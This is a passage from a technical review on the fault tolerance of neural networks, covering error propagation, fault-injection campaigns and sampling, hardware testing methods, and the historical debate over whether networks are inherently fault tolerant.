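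For networks with many layers, *From Arithmetic to Logic* gives a simple model of how errors accumulate. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by a gain λ and adds new squared error ν from its own faults. After L layers, the expected squared error is

ν · (1 − λ^(2L))/(1 − λ²)

With 50 layers, this levels off at about 5ν for λ = 0.9, but reaches 50ν for λ = 1 and about 66,000ν for λ = 1.1. Real layers differ in gain, so the model is more useful for explaining why depth can be harmless or disastrous than for predicting the error of a particular network.

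Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, look back on experiments they first published in 2017. They flipped single bits in simulated chips that ran four image classifiers, with 3,000 random faults for each hardware component. The size of an error mattered more than the number of values it reached. In the classifier AlexNet, 80 per cent of the wrong values that changed the answer lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with under 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Number formats that can represent very large values were also much more vulnerable.

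Pooling, which many image networks use to shrink their intermediate results, stops some errors completely. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small group, so an error in any other value disappears unless it makes that value the largest. In AlexNet, pooling and rectification together stopped about 84 per cent of the faults before the last layer. Neither stops a huge positive error, because the erroneous value is then the largest in every group that contains it.

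Li and colleagues also collect results from later studies of image networks, in which roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of injected errors reached the final output. The studies injected errors at different levels and used different number formats, so comparing their figures is not a reliable way to rank the networks. The group's later method, Ranger, limits values to the range seen in fault-free runs. This adds an upper limit to networks that use ReLU, which has none. Across eight networks, Ranger improved resilience by a factor of 3 to 50 without reducing accuracy.

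### Normalisation and residual connections

Normalisation rescales a set of values to keep them in a convenient range, and it can contain an error or spread it. AlexNet's first two layers rescale each value using a few neighbouring values. Li and colleagues found that this shrank large errors, and that faults in those layers rarely changed the network's answer.

Language models usually normalise thousands of values together. One common method subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a fault replaces one of n values with an enormous number M. The mean becomes about M/n and the standard deviation about M/√n. After normalisation, the faulty value is about √n, and all the others are close to −1/√n, whatever they were before. Normalisation therefore limits the size of the error but erases nearly all the information in the other values. With 4,096 values,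 the faulty value becomes about 64 and the other 4,095 all become about −0.016.

*ReaLM* (2025) reports this effect in language models. A single large error before normalisation skewed the mean and standard deviation, which drastically changed the other values. Parts of the model whose results went straight into normalisation were much less resilient than the rest. Several small errors can have a very different effect from one large error with the same total, because they do not distort the scale in the same way.

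Residual connections add a block's input x to its result g(x), giving x + g(x). If the input contains an error e, the output error is

e + g(x + e) − g(x)

The first term carries the old error past the block unchanged, so the error can persist even if g suppresses it. But an error that starts inside g is added to an error-free x, which preserves the information from earlier blocks. Suppose each of 32 blocks adds a further error one tenth as large as the one it receives. The error grows 21-fold if these additions always point in the same direction, but only by about 17 per cent if they point in unrelated directions.

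*Not All Errors Are Equal* finds that nonlinear functions and residual connections together often reduce errors in the early and middle blocks of language models. It also finds that steps which increase the number of values dilute errors, while steps which decrease it amplify them. In the language model Phi, one step expands 3,072 values to 16,384. Expansion alone doesn't remove an error, since one wrong input can affect all 16,384 outputs, but it may leave smaller deviations for later steps to suppress. An error that changes a token can also affect every later token, because the model generates each token from the ones before it.

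## How is fault tolerance measured by fault injection?

To find out how a particular network behaves under faults, engineers usually run a fault injection campaign, in which they put modelled faults into the network, run it and count the outcomes. They rely on testing because worst-case bounds on error propagation can be thousands of times too high, and less pessimistic estimates assume that faults are small or random.

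### A campaign step by step

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a campaign on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits with about 3.3 million weights. They first chose the trained network, 37 test images and a fault model in which one bit of one weight sticks at 0 or 1. With 32 bits per weight and two stuck values per bit, there are about 210 million possible faults. Because these faults are permanent, they did not have to choose when to inject each one, whereas a campaign on transient faults in intermediate values also has to draw a time or an input for each fault.

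Next, they ran the fault-free network on all the images and stored its answers, known as the golden results. For each fault, the program changed the bit, ran the images again and compared the answers with the golden results. It then restored the weight so that faults didn't accumulate across tests.

The comparison puts each outcome into one of three classes:

- masked: the output is identical to the golden result
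- safe: the confidence in the top class changes by less than 5 per cent
- unsafe: the confidence changes by more than that, or a different class comes top

"Unsafe" therefore includes some correct answers. Other campaigns need more classes because a fault can stop the program. Tung and colleagues count a run as a hang if it takes more than twice as long as the fault-free run, and they record hardware alarms separately.

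Comparing predictions with the golden results reveals changes that may not affect accuracy. If a fault makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same although twenty predictions have changed.

The fault model also affects the result. Exactly half of these stuck-at faults do nothing because the bit already has the stuck value, so flipping the same bits instead would double the measured share of unsafe outcomes.

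Processing one image took 47 milliseconds on the researchers' server, and testing one fault took about 1.7 seconds. Testing all 210 million faults this way would have taken more than 11 years, so they tested a random sample from each layer.

### How many injections are enough?

The required sample size depends on how precisely the researchers want to know the share of faults with a certain outcome:

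n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, p is the expected share, and t is a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent). If p is unknown, 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point and a very large N, the sample size n approaches 1.96² × 0.25/0.01², or 9,604.

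The terms with N are the finite-population correction, which reduces the sample when it would otherwise include much of the population. Ruospo and colleagues also tested an object detector whose first layer had 27,648 possible faults and needed 7,128 injections. Its largest layer had 302 million possible faults and needed 9,604 injections. Beyond a few million possible faults, a larger network needs almost no extra injections.

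That margin accounts only for the choice of faults. The tests used 37 images for the digit classifier and only seven for the object detector. One picture of several horses, which the faulty detector labelled as a single sheep, produced about 10 per cent more unsafe outcomes when the faults were in the first layer. A different set of images could change the result by more than the stated one point.

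A sample of this size is also nearly blind to rare faults. If one location in a million is critical, the probability that 9,604 random injections miss every critical location is

(1 − 0.000001)^9,604 ≈ 0.99

If about 300 of a layer's 302 million possible faults were critical, a campaign of 9,604 random injections would probably miss them all, and the estimated critical share would be zero, plus or minus one percentage point. Finding no critical fault in that many injections does support a tighter bound of about 1 in 3,200, but the true share in this example is about one in a million. It would take about three million injections to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting even one critical fault. Any random sample has this weakness, including the random tests of links that Phatak and Koren ran in the 1990s.

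*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites a comparison on U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. In that comparison, random fault-injection campaigns and badly specified statistical ones failed to reveal the network's sensitive parameters.

### Sampling by layer, bit and value

Stratified sampling divides the possible faults into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. The overall estimate is then

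p̂ = Σ Wₖ · p̂ₖ

where Wₖ is the share of all faults that belong to stratum k and p̂ₖ is the critical share found there.

Suppose the one-in-a-million critical faults are all flips of the highest exponent bit in a layer with 1 per cent of the weights. That stratum contains 1 in 3,200 of the network's bits, and 0.32 per cent of its flips are critical. If 9,604 injections were sampled from the whole network, about three would fall in the stratum. If all 9,604 were made within the stratum, they would produce about 31 critical faults.

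Stratifying by layer and bit works well here because the critical faults are concentrated in one stratum, but it would gain nothing if they were spread evenly across strata. It also requires many injections. A network with 100 layers and 32-bit weights has 3,200 strata, so 9,604 injections in each would total almost 31 million.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce the cost by also dividing faults according to the value they corrupt. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes an intermediate value of 0.5 enormous but shrinks a value of 3 almost to zero. For each layer and bit, their program groups values that a flip changes by similar amounts. It gives each group a risk score rₖ between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change, and assigns injections in proportion to

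Wₖ · √(rₖ(1 − rₖ))

where Wₖ is now the group's share of the values in that layer. Common groups with scores near 0.5 get the most injections, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict.

TreeFI was tested on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough for an exhaustive campaign of 9.4 million faults in intermediate values. It needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an older method that stratified only by layer and bit needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. TreeFI was also closer to the exhaustive results for the most vulnerable layers and bits, mainly because it weighted each group by how often its values occur.

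The saving depends on the risk score, which the program calculates from fault-free values without testing how a flip affects the network's answer. A group with a score near 0 gets very few injections, so they could miss a small change that is critical. Of the 88 settings tested for the scoring formula, 28 missed the target of one percentage point for at least one layer and bit. Most of these 28 made the score switch too sharply between 0 and 1.

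*ISimDL* (2023) uses importance sampling, which more often draws faults that are expected to have larger effects. Researchers then have to weight the results to estimate the true share of faults that are critical. A fault drawn 100 times as often as it would naturally occur gets a hundredth of the weight.

### Tools that inject faults in software

*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) presented an early tool for large fault-injection campaigns and compared it with a real chip. The chip ran a three-layer digit classifier while the researchers lowered the voltage of the memory that held its weights, which caused bit errors. Counters on the chip measured the error rate. The tool then flipped random bits at the same rates in a simulated copy of the classifier, and the copy's classification errors differed from the chip's by 12 per cent on average.

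This is good evidence that random bit flips can represent low-voltage memory errors in a small network. Errors occurred only in the weight memory, so this is not evidence about faults in multipliers or control circuits.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent tool, Intel's PyTorchALFI, for networks built in the PyTorch framework. The tool draws all the faults before the test begins and stores them in a table, where each column specifies one fault by its layer, its position in the layer and the bit to flip. It can change weights in advance, but intermediate values exist only while the network runs, so it changes them using hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a layer has produced its output.

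Storing the faults lets a developer run the healthy network, the faulty one and a protected version side by side on the same images. The faulty and protected versions receive the same faults, so chance differences in the faults cannot explain a better result from the protected version. The tool can also choose layers for injection in proportion to their size. If it chose every layer equally often, each weight in a small layer would receive faults far more often than each weight in a large one.

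In one example, a single weight fault per image gave the classifier VGG-16 a silent error rate of 11.8 per cent. The test flipped only exponent bits. If flips in the other 24 bits of each weight were harmless, the rate across all 32 bits would be about 3 per cent. LLMFI is a similar fault injection tool for language models.

### From software to real chips

Software injection is fast, but its results are only as realistic as its fault model. Other methods include more of the hardware but are slower or offer less control or visibility.

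| Method | Control over the fault | Realism | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | exact value and bit | depends on the fault model | under 5 hours for 9,604 faults on 37 images (Ruospo and colleagues) |
| Circuit simulation | exact wire or register | includes effects inside the chip, but the initial fault is still a model | over 3 million simulator-hours for 63 small programs (Tung and colleagues) |
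| Particle beam | only the target area and the beam | real transient faults | at least 24 hours of beam time per network (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*) |
| Defective chips | none | real manufacturing defects or ageing, in a few chips | about 1,200 hours of checking per wrong output on a typical defective processor (Mitra and colleagues) |

Circuit simulation is slow, so researchers look for ways to do less of it. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with only two of its processor blocks and discarded faults that a test program could not reach, which cut the candidate faults for one program from 6,925 to 1,507. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) runs most of the network in software and simulates only the multiplier array that contains the fault. In one comparison, simulating a single layer took 76 minutes on the full chip and 6 seconds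 on the array alone. Complete campaigns took only 6 per cent longer than software injection.

They also compared the two methods on ten image classifiers. Software injection changed the predicted class in 2.98 per cent of tests on average, compared with 0.55 per cent when the faults began in the simulated circuit. Many circuit faults never reached the software, for example because the array multiplied a corrupted weight by zero.

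The neutron study of GPUs found the opposite error: flipping single bits in software produced too few critical errors in YOLOv3, an object detector. A mixture of single-bit flips, random values and faults affecting 32 threads at once produced 3.53 times as many critical errors in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.66 times as many in 32-bit arithmetic, which brought the shares of critical errors close to those under the neutron beam.

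The two findings are compatible. Flipping a bit in software can overestimate the harm from faults because it skips the stage at which the hardware masks them, but it can also underestimate the harm because the faults that get through often corrupt more than one bit. Which effect is larger depends on the chip and on what the researchers count. The close match with the beam results calls for some caution because the software tests used only images on which the beam had already caused critical errors. The comparison between single flips and the mixture is fairer because both used the same images.

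Beam experiments compress long exposure to natural radiation into a short test. In one set of tests, the neutron beam was more than 100 million times as intense as the natural flux at sea level, and the tests represented over 380,000 years of normal operation. The researchers kept errors below one per 1,000 program runs so that two particles would rarely disturb the same run. A monitoring program restarted software that stopped responding, and a switch cut the power when the whole computer froze.

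Testing a chip with a radiation beam shows that a fault occurred, but seldom where. Because researchers can observe only a few signals inside a real chip, *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) uses circuit simulation. A beam test also has to check both that the system is running and that its answers are correct. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports seven interruptions of the operating system and one silent fault that made the classifier return the same class every time. A monitor that only checked for a response would have missed the silent fault.

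Defective chips provide the most direct evidence about permanent and intermittent faults in service. Tung and colleagues note that Amazon and others have studied language model training on faulty or aged hardware. But researchers can test only the defects they happen to find, and a few chips are too small a sample to show how common each type of defect is.

### Choosing a metric

A curve of accuracy against fault rate suits memory that makes many errors, such as memory run at low voltage. Reagen and colleagues found that accuracy typically stayed level up to a threshold and then fell steeply. For the per-layer curves, they tested 150 random fault patterns at each rate, because two patterns with the same number of flips can do very different damage. In one digit classifier, at a rate of one flip per 1,000 bits, a few very harmful patterns raised the average classification error to 12.2 per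 cent, while the median was 6.8 per cent.

Fault rates can also make large networks look less fault-tolerant than they are, because the same rate flips more bits in a network with more weights. With 16-bit weights, the digit classifier tolerated a fault rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ without losing accuracy, while VGG16 tolerated only 4 × 10⁻⁹, a rate 1,500 times lower. But VGG16 has about 225 times as many weights, so those rates correspond to about 58 flipped bits in the digit classifier and 9 in VGG16, a difference of less than sevenfold.

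The share of critical outcomes is useful for rare faults because it describes what happens after a fault occurs. But it can be misleading when used to judge protection. In the neutron tests, error-correcting memory reduced the number of silent errors in an older version of YOLO, yet the share that were critical rose from 8 to 61 per cent because the memory had mostly removed errors that would not have changed the detections.

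The worst single fault matters when one wrong answer would be unacceptable. A random fault injection campaign can only show that the worst fault is at least as bad as the worst one it found. An exhaustive test or a mathematical bound is needed to set an upper limit on how bad the worst fault can be.

An operator who wants to know how often a system will fail needs a rate per hour, which combines how often faults occur with how often they are critical:

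R = Σ λᵢ · cᵢ

Here λᵢ is the fault rate of part i of the hardware and cᵢ is the share of its faults that are critical. Doubling a network's size might halve the critical share, but if it also doubles the memory exposed to faults, R stays the same.

A beam test measures the combined rate directly. Dividing the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimetre gives the cross-section σ, the effective area in which a particle causes an error. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, give the rate under a particle flux Φ as

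λ = Φ · σ

If a chip makes 50 critical errors while exposed to 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, its cross-section is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. At sea level, where about 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, that means one error in 154 million hours. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would have one about every 64 days. With only 50 errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 28 per cent either way.

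Sotiropoulos and colleagues simulated a network that selects collisions for the Belle II particle-physics experiment. Testing one fault at a time in each of its 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, so they injected many faults per run, at a rate far above the natural one. Their times to failure are therefore useful only for comparison. In the same simulations, the average time to failure depended on where failures were detected. It was 110 microseconds at the final output but 44 microseconds, or 60 per cent less, at monitors between the stages, because a stalled stage takes time to affect the output.

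### Random and worst-case faults

Radiation and manufacturing defects do not preferentially affect a network's most sensitive weights, so averaging over random faults is a sensible way to measure their effect. Deliberately chosen faults do far more harm. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues review research in which flipping 13 chosen bits, out of 93 million weight bits, made an image classifier malfunction. There are more than 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 of those bits, so random fault injection has almost no chance of testing a particular set.

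Wu, Wang and Grama (2024), in *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, define both kinds of damage for a network h, an input x and its correct answer y. Let U(h) be the set of networks that faults can turn h into, and let ℓ be the loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one:

random loss = average of ℓ(h′(x), y) over the faulty networks h′ in U(h)

worst-case loss = largest ℓ(h′(x), y) for any h′ in U(h)

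The average weights each faulty network by its probability. Suppose three equally likely faults each make the network wrong on a different third of the inputs. The loss under a random fault is then 1/3 on average. The worst-case loss, which picks the worst fault separately for each input, is 1, because every input has a fault that makes the network wrong. Any one of these faults, left in place for all inputs, makes only 1/3 of the answers wrong.

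Wu and colleagues then ask how many training examples a learner needs to find a classifier almost as fault tolerant as the best one available. For random faults, their upper limit has the same form as for ordinary learning without faults:

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

up to a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the available classifiers can label data, ε is the permitted gap from the best classifier and δ is the permitted probability of missing it. For chosen faults, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of faulty versions of each classifier, even when d is only 1. A learner may have to see examples that expose each of those versions.

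This growth does not occur for some restricted kinds of fault. If faults can only delete connections in a network of units with step functions, the required number of examples grows polynomially with the size of the network, even though the number of possible sets of deleted connections grows exponentially. These results concern how hard it is to find the most tolerant classifier available, which may still fail badly when a fault occurs.

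## Are neural networks fault tolerant by nature?

Many researchers in the 1980s expected neural networks to tolerate faults without any special design. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) described a network that recalls a whole stored pattern from part of it, and reported that the network's collective properties are "only weakly sensitive to" the failure of individual devices. In a 1991 practical guide, Nelson and Illingworth wrote that neural networks are "extremely fault tolerant" and that a percentage of the units can stop working without much effect.

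The claim rested partly on an analogy with the brain. Brain cells die throughout life without noticeably affecting a person's ability to walk or understand speech, and even a severe injury often weakens a skill without abolishing it. Supporters also pointed out that a network has many units, each doing a small part of the work, and that training spreads what it learns over all its weights, so losing one unit or weight should not erase anything in particular. The analogy is imperfect because a brain keeps learning after an injury, while a trained network's weights usually stay fixed.

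Protzel, Palumbo and Arras (1989) made a stronger claim in *Fault-Tolerance of a Neural Network Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem*. An engineer could remove the extra parts from a conventional fault-tolerant system to get a simpler one that works equally well until something breaks. They suggested that a neural network's tolerance seems inseparable from its function, so no simpler and more fragile version exists. Others were already sceptical, including Michael Carter of the University of New Hampshire, who had called the property an illusion in the title of a 1988 paper.

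### The best evidence for the claim

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip, or tour, through a set of cities. Protzel and colleagues simulated a network that Hopfield and Tank designed for this problem in 1985. For n cities, the network has n² units in a grid, with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. An active unit in row X and column i means that city X is the i-th stop, so a valid tour has exactly one active unit in every row and column. The designer sets the weights in advance, and the units influence one another until they settle into a state that represents a fairly short tour.

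The original equations often settled into invalid states. Only 15 per cent of runs with 10 cities gave a valid tour, and none did with 50. Protzel and colleagues added a term that penalised invalid states, after which all but one of their fault-free runs succeeded. To simulate faults, they then held up to 13 units at 0 or at 1, using five maps each of 10, 20 and 30 cities and five random starting states per map. Three of the more than 4,000 runs failed to produce a valid tour.

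The tours were also good. Healthy networks averaged a little over 0.8 on a scale where the shortest known tour scores 1 and an average random tour scores 0. Units stuck at 0 hardly changed the score and sometimes improved it. This surprised the researchers so much that they used a second simulator to look for programming errors. Units stuck at 1 did more harm, but only when there were many of them relative to the number of cities.

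Protzel and colleagues thought the probable explanation was that the network represents the problem redundantly. A tour is a round trip that can start at any of its n cities and run in either direction, so 2n states represent the same tour. A unit stuck at 0 rules out only the two states that put its city in its position. In the 30-city network, 13 such faults rule out at most 26 of the 60 states that represent the best tour. A unit stuck at 1 rules out all but two of those states, so the best tour is still available. A second unit stuck at 1 fixes the number of stops between two cities, which may not match the best tour.

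The researchers never placed two faults in the same row or column, and they warned readers to keep this in mind. This excluded the most dangerous combination, two units stuck at 1 in one row or column. Two in the same row put one city in two positions, and two in the same column put two cities in one position, so either pair makes a valid tour impossible. With faults at random positions, five units stuck at 1 would make a valid tour impossible in the 30-city network about half the time, and 13 would do so in 99.8 per cent of cases, although the same network can tolerate 13 faults of the other type.

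The evidence also comes from fewer independent tests than there were runs. Once there were two or more faults, all five starting states led to the same tour, so those five runs amounted to one test.

Protzel, Palumbo and Arras (1993), in *Performance and fault-tolerance of neural networks for optimization*, extended the work to the assignment problem, which is to find the best match between two sets of items, such as workers and jobs. They also considered using a network to reallocate tasks while a distributed computer system is being reconfigured. This practical use makes the result more useful, but the result concerns networks whose weights a designer has chosen for an optimisation problem. In 1989 the researchers did not know of a less redundant way to represent the travelling salesman problem, so they had nothing to compare their network with.

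### When one weight is enough

Multilayer perceptrons trained by backpropagation gave much worse results. In his 1992 thesis, *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, Bruce Segee trained networks with 100 hidden units to return the sine of any number between −6 and 6. He then set each weight to zero in turn and measured the root-mean-square error. Losing the most important weight raised the error by between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on the training method, which is two to four times the error of a network that always returns 0 (0.707). When Segee kept removing whichever weight did the most further damage, the error eventually exceeded 20 times the root-mean-square value of the sine wave.

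Having many units did not make the networks fault tolerant because the computation was poorly distributed among them. Some units contributed little, and others can make large contributions that cancel. For example, two units could produce an output of 0.1 by contributing 0.05 each, or by contributing 3.0 and −2.9. If the first unit fails, the output becomes 0.05 in the first case and −2.9 in the second. Ordinary training does not favour the safer arrangement because it measures only the error of the fault-free network, which is the same in both cases.

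Other work supports this explanation. Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993), in *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed that standard backpropagation does not produce the networks that best withstand the destruction of units. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* demonstrates that networks that compute the same function can differ significantly in reliability when hardware fails. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tolerance is inseparable from function. Tolerance depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happens to find.

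Segee obtained far better results on the same task with a radial basis function network, in which each unit responds mainly to inputs near its own centre. He spaced 100 units evenly over the range. No matter how many weights he removed, even in the most damaging order, the network never did worse than one that always returned 0. With 200 units, the weights were about half as large, and each loss did about half the damage. Supporters of inherent tolerance had expected all networks to behave this way. But the tolerance depended on choosing units that suited the function, and with a badly matched width it fell to about that of the multilayer perceptron.

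A trained network can depend much more on some weights and units than on others, as Troudet and Merrill (1992) showed in *Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Neurocontrol Architectures*. They tested a network that controls the pitch rate and speed of a simulated fighter aircraft. It has 13 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and two outputs, one for fuel flow and one for the angle of the engine nozzle. They set every weight and every hidden unit to zero, one at a time, and simulated the aircraft's responses to a pilot's commands.

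| Part set to zero | Number | Control became unstable | Control became noticeably worse | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into the first hidden layer | 130 | 1 | 3 | 126 |
| Weight between the hidden layers | 100 | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| Weight into the output layer | 20 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Unit in the first hidden layer | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unit in the second hidden layer | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

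Only 2 per cent of the weights were essential for stability, compared with a quarter of the hidden units. Within the output layer, the simulated aircraft kept flying acceptably when up to four randomly chosen weights into the fuel output were missing, but losing either one of two particular weights into the nozzle output made it unstable.

A controller is a severe test of fault tolerance because its errors affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's error on one image usually doesn't affect the next. A wrong command changes the aircraft's motion, which the network then receives as input, and the next command may make matters worse. Losing one of the critical weights produced oscillations that kept growing.

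### Spare units that add little

Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, tested the hypothesis that larger networks withstand more damage, as they should if tolerance came simply from having many units. They compared networks with different numbers of hidden units on a pattern-recognition task. They found some graceful degradation, but more hidden units did not significantly improve tolerance, and too many seemed to be a liability. A network without a hidden layer was considerably less tolerant than all the others, including one with fewer weights, so the arrangement of the weights evidently mattered more than their number.

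A year earlier, the same researchers had reported in *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons* (Emmerson and Damper, 1992) that resistance to damage did increase with the number of hidden units, though the finding was sensitive to how they measured performance. Together, the two results suggest that any benefit from extra units is modest and can disappear under a different metric.

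Segee cut a network from 100 hidden units to 30 during training, each time removing the unit that contributed least. He then compared its fault tolerance with that of a network that had started from the same weights and kept all its units. The two did not differ significantly, so the extra 70 units had added almost nothing to the larger network's tolerance.

Piuri simulated many networks that sorted patterns into six classes, from the smallest that could do this to networks about twice that size. A faulty unit caused large errors in the smallest, as one would expect of a network with no spare units. But the error rose again in some of the largest networks, which Piuri attributed to the sensitivity of highly redundant structures.

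Spare capacity is therefore necessary for tolerance, but ordinary training may leave it unused. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, a study of character recognition, similarly concludes that fault tolerance is not self-evident and that a suitable learning scheme has to activate it. Emmerson and Damper used a simple modification called augmentation to make their surplus units improve tolerance. However, Phatak and Koren later proved that tolerating every possible single fault requires at least triple redundancy.

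### The type of fault can reverse the result

*Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, 1989) found that a design change can make a network more tolerant of one fault and less tolerant of another. CMAC, a network for controlling robots, works like a lookup table with overlapping entries. For each input, it adds up C stored weights, and nearby inputs share many weights. With a larger C, each weight affects a wider range of inputs.

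The researchers trained networks with 250 weights to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, with C set to 4, 8 or 16. They then either set weights to zero, starting with the largest, or saturated them by driving them to the end of their range, starting with the smallest. These orders produce the largest error for each type of fault, although the researchers never damaged two weights that the same input used. As C increased, the networks became more tolerant of zeroed weights and less tolerant of saturated ones. Networks with 50 and 1,000 weights followed the same trends.

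A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the output should be 1. With C = 4, each weight is about 0.25, and losing one causes an error of 0.25 at about 4 neighbouring input values. With C = 16, the error is only 0.0625, though it affects about 16 values, and the root-mean-square error over the whole range is half as large. Now suppose that a weight near 0 jumps to 1. The error is about 1 for either value of C, but with C = 16 it affects about 16 values instead of 4, so the root-mean-square error is twice as large.

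The opposite advice could also apply to a different task. When the network had to learn a sudden step, it needed some very large weights near the step. Losing one of them moved the step or split it in two, and the damage was less extensive when C was small. Carter and colleagues noted that a classifier has to learn such steps at the boundaries between classes, so a fault could shift a boundary.

In the aircraft controller, similar defects could have very different effects. Troudet and Merrill based their simulation on Intel's ETANN chip, which stores each weight as the difference between the electrical charges of two cells. If both cells leak, the weight falls to zero. If only one leaks, the weight may end up anywhere between −1 and 1, the limits of its range. The controller was much less tolerant of weights at those limits than of weights at zero. Troudet and Merrill also tested small errors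 in all the weights at once. With weights accurate to 8 bits, the aircraft flew almost normally, but at 4 bits or fewer it became unstable.

Piuri found a similar contrast between single connections and whole units. One wrong connection had very little effect on the classifications, and so did several at once if they were few compared with the total. But one wrong unit often caused many wrong classifications. Whether these networks seem fault tolerant therefore depends on whether one tests only their weights or also their units.

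*Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* concludes that even networks of Hopfield's type are not inherently fault tolerant, and that their tolerance depends on the information they store as well as on the fault model. The same hardware could thus be reliable with one set of stored patterns but not with another.

### Tasks and pass marks

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. A classifier tolerates any error too small to change the class it chooses, whereas every change in the output of a network that approximates a function counts as an error.

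*A probabilistic model for the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons* describes a small classifier with binary inputs and outputs that could tolerate random errors in its weights with a standard deviation of up to 22 per cent of each weight's value. In Segee's sine networks, changing a weight by 10 per cent did about a tenth as much damage as losing it. For the most important weight, this change would add roughly 0.14 to 0.28 to the error, or 20 to 40 per cent of the size of the sine wave. The networks differ in more than their task, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Single faulty units also caused many errors in Piuri's classifiers, so classification does not guarantee fault tolerance.

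Whether researchers report the average or the worst case matters as much. The average effect of a single fault in the aircraft controller would be small, because 235 of the 250 connection weights hardly mattered, but in the worst case a fault makes the aircraft unstable. Segee warned that adding weights that do nothing improves the average. If a network has 10 weights and losing one of them is disastrous, adding 90 idle weights cuts the average damage per fault to a tenth, although the same faults still do the same damage.

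The root-mean-square error hid local damage in the CMAC experiments. A single fault could raise it tenfold, but only from about 0.001 to 0.01, and nearly all of the increase came from a small range of inputs. Carter and colleagues pointed out that such a fault could be devastating for a robot working in that range.

The researchers also set different standards for success. Protzel and colleagues counted a slightly longer tour as a good result, because even their fault-free travelling salesman network seldom found the shortest one. Piuri asked whether neural networks are completely fault tolerant, so he counted any remaining error as a failure. He concluded that they are not, but advised designers to rely on a network's own tolerance whenever the remaining error is acceptable for the application. The two positions are closer than they look, and the travelling salesman network would also fail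 Piuri's test.

### What relearning can repair

Some supporters of inherent tolerance relied on a network's ability to learn again after damage. Piuri worked out when this can restore a network exactly. Suppose that unit j in a layer of H units has failed and contributes nothing. The next layer will receive the same sums as before if, for each of its units k, the other connections change by amounts Δw that satisfy

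Σ Δwₖₕ · xₕ = wₖⱼ · xⱼ

for every input pattern, where the sum runs over all the surviving units h. The right-hand side is what the failed unit used to contribute, and the left-hand side is what the survivors have to add to replace it.

Each pattern gives one equation for unit k, and there are H − 1 changes to choose. In a layer of 10 units, the nine survivors could normally compensate exactly for the lost unit on up to nine patterns. With 100 patterns, an exact solution would exist only if the units' outputs happened to be related in a way that allowed one. The condition is stricter than necessary, since later layers can also adjust and a classifier can give the right answer with slightly different sums. But it shows why relearning may fail even with unlimited training time.

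In Piuri's simulations, relearning corrected almost all the damage from faulty connections but only part of the damage from faulty units. The remaining error was much larger when the original training had stopped early. A faulty output unit was the worst case because there are no later units to compensate for it. Networks with five layers behaved much like those with three, but when the total number of units was similar, a fault in the first layer did more harm in the five-layer networks because that layer was smaller.

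Troudet and Merrill had more success with retraining. They set each of the aircraft controller's 15 most critical weights in turn to −1, 0 and 1, and retrained the network each time. The retrained network performed excellently in 44 of the 45 cases. They did the same with the eight most critical hidden units and succeeded in all 24 cases. In one example, retraining greatly reduced the weight from the faulty unit to the nozzle output and adjusted the other weights into that output to compensate.

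These results are compatible with Piuri's. All eight units were in hidden layers, where the rest of the network can compensate, and the test required only that the aircraft follow the pilot's commands well, even if some error remained. Retraining may require a much wider range of commands than the pilot is giving at the time. Troudet and Merrill left open whether the damaged network could fly the aircraft during retraining or a second controller would have to take over.

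## How much tolerance can redundancy and training add?

Relearning begins only after a fault has appeared, and in Piuri's simulations it often left some error. Designers can instead prepare a network in advance by giving it extra parts or changing how it learns. Extra parts alone don't guarantee fault tolerance. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* (Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka, 1994) describes a network with two hidden units that checks whether a string of six bits is symmetrical. Losing one unit is catastrophic, even in a larger network trained for the same task in the usual way.

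### Copying the hidden units

Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, worked out how much fault tolerance systematic copying can add. Their fault model covers one permanent stuck-at fault at a time, which holds a weight at 0, +W or −W.

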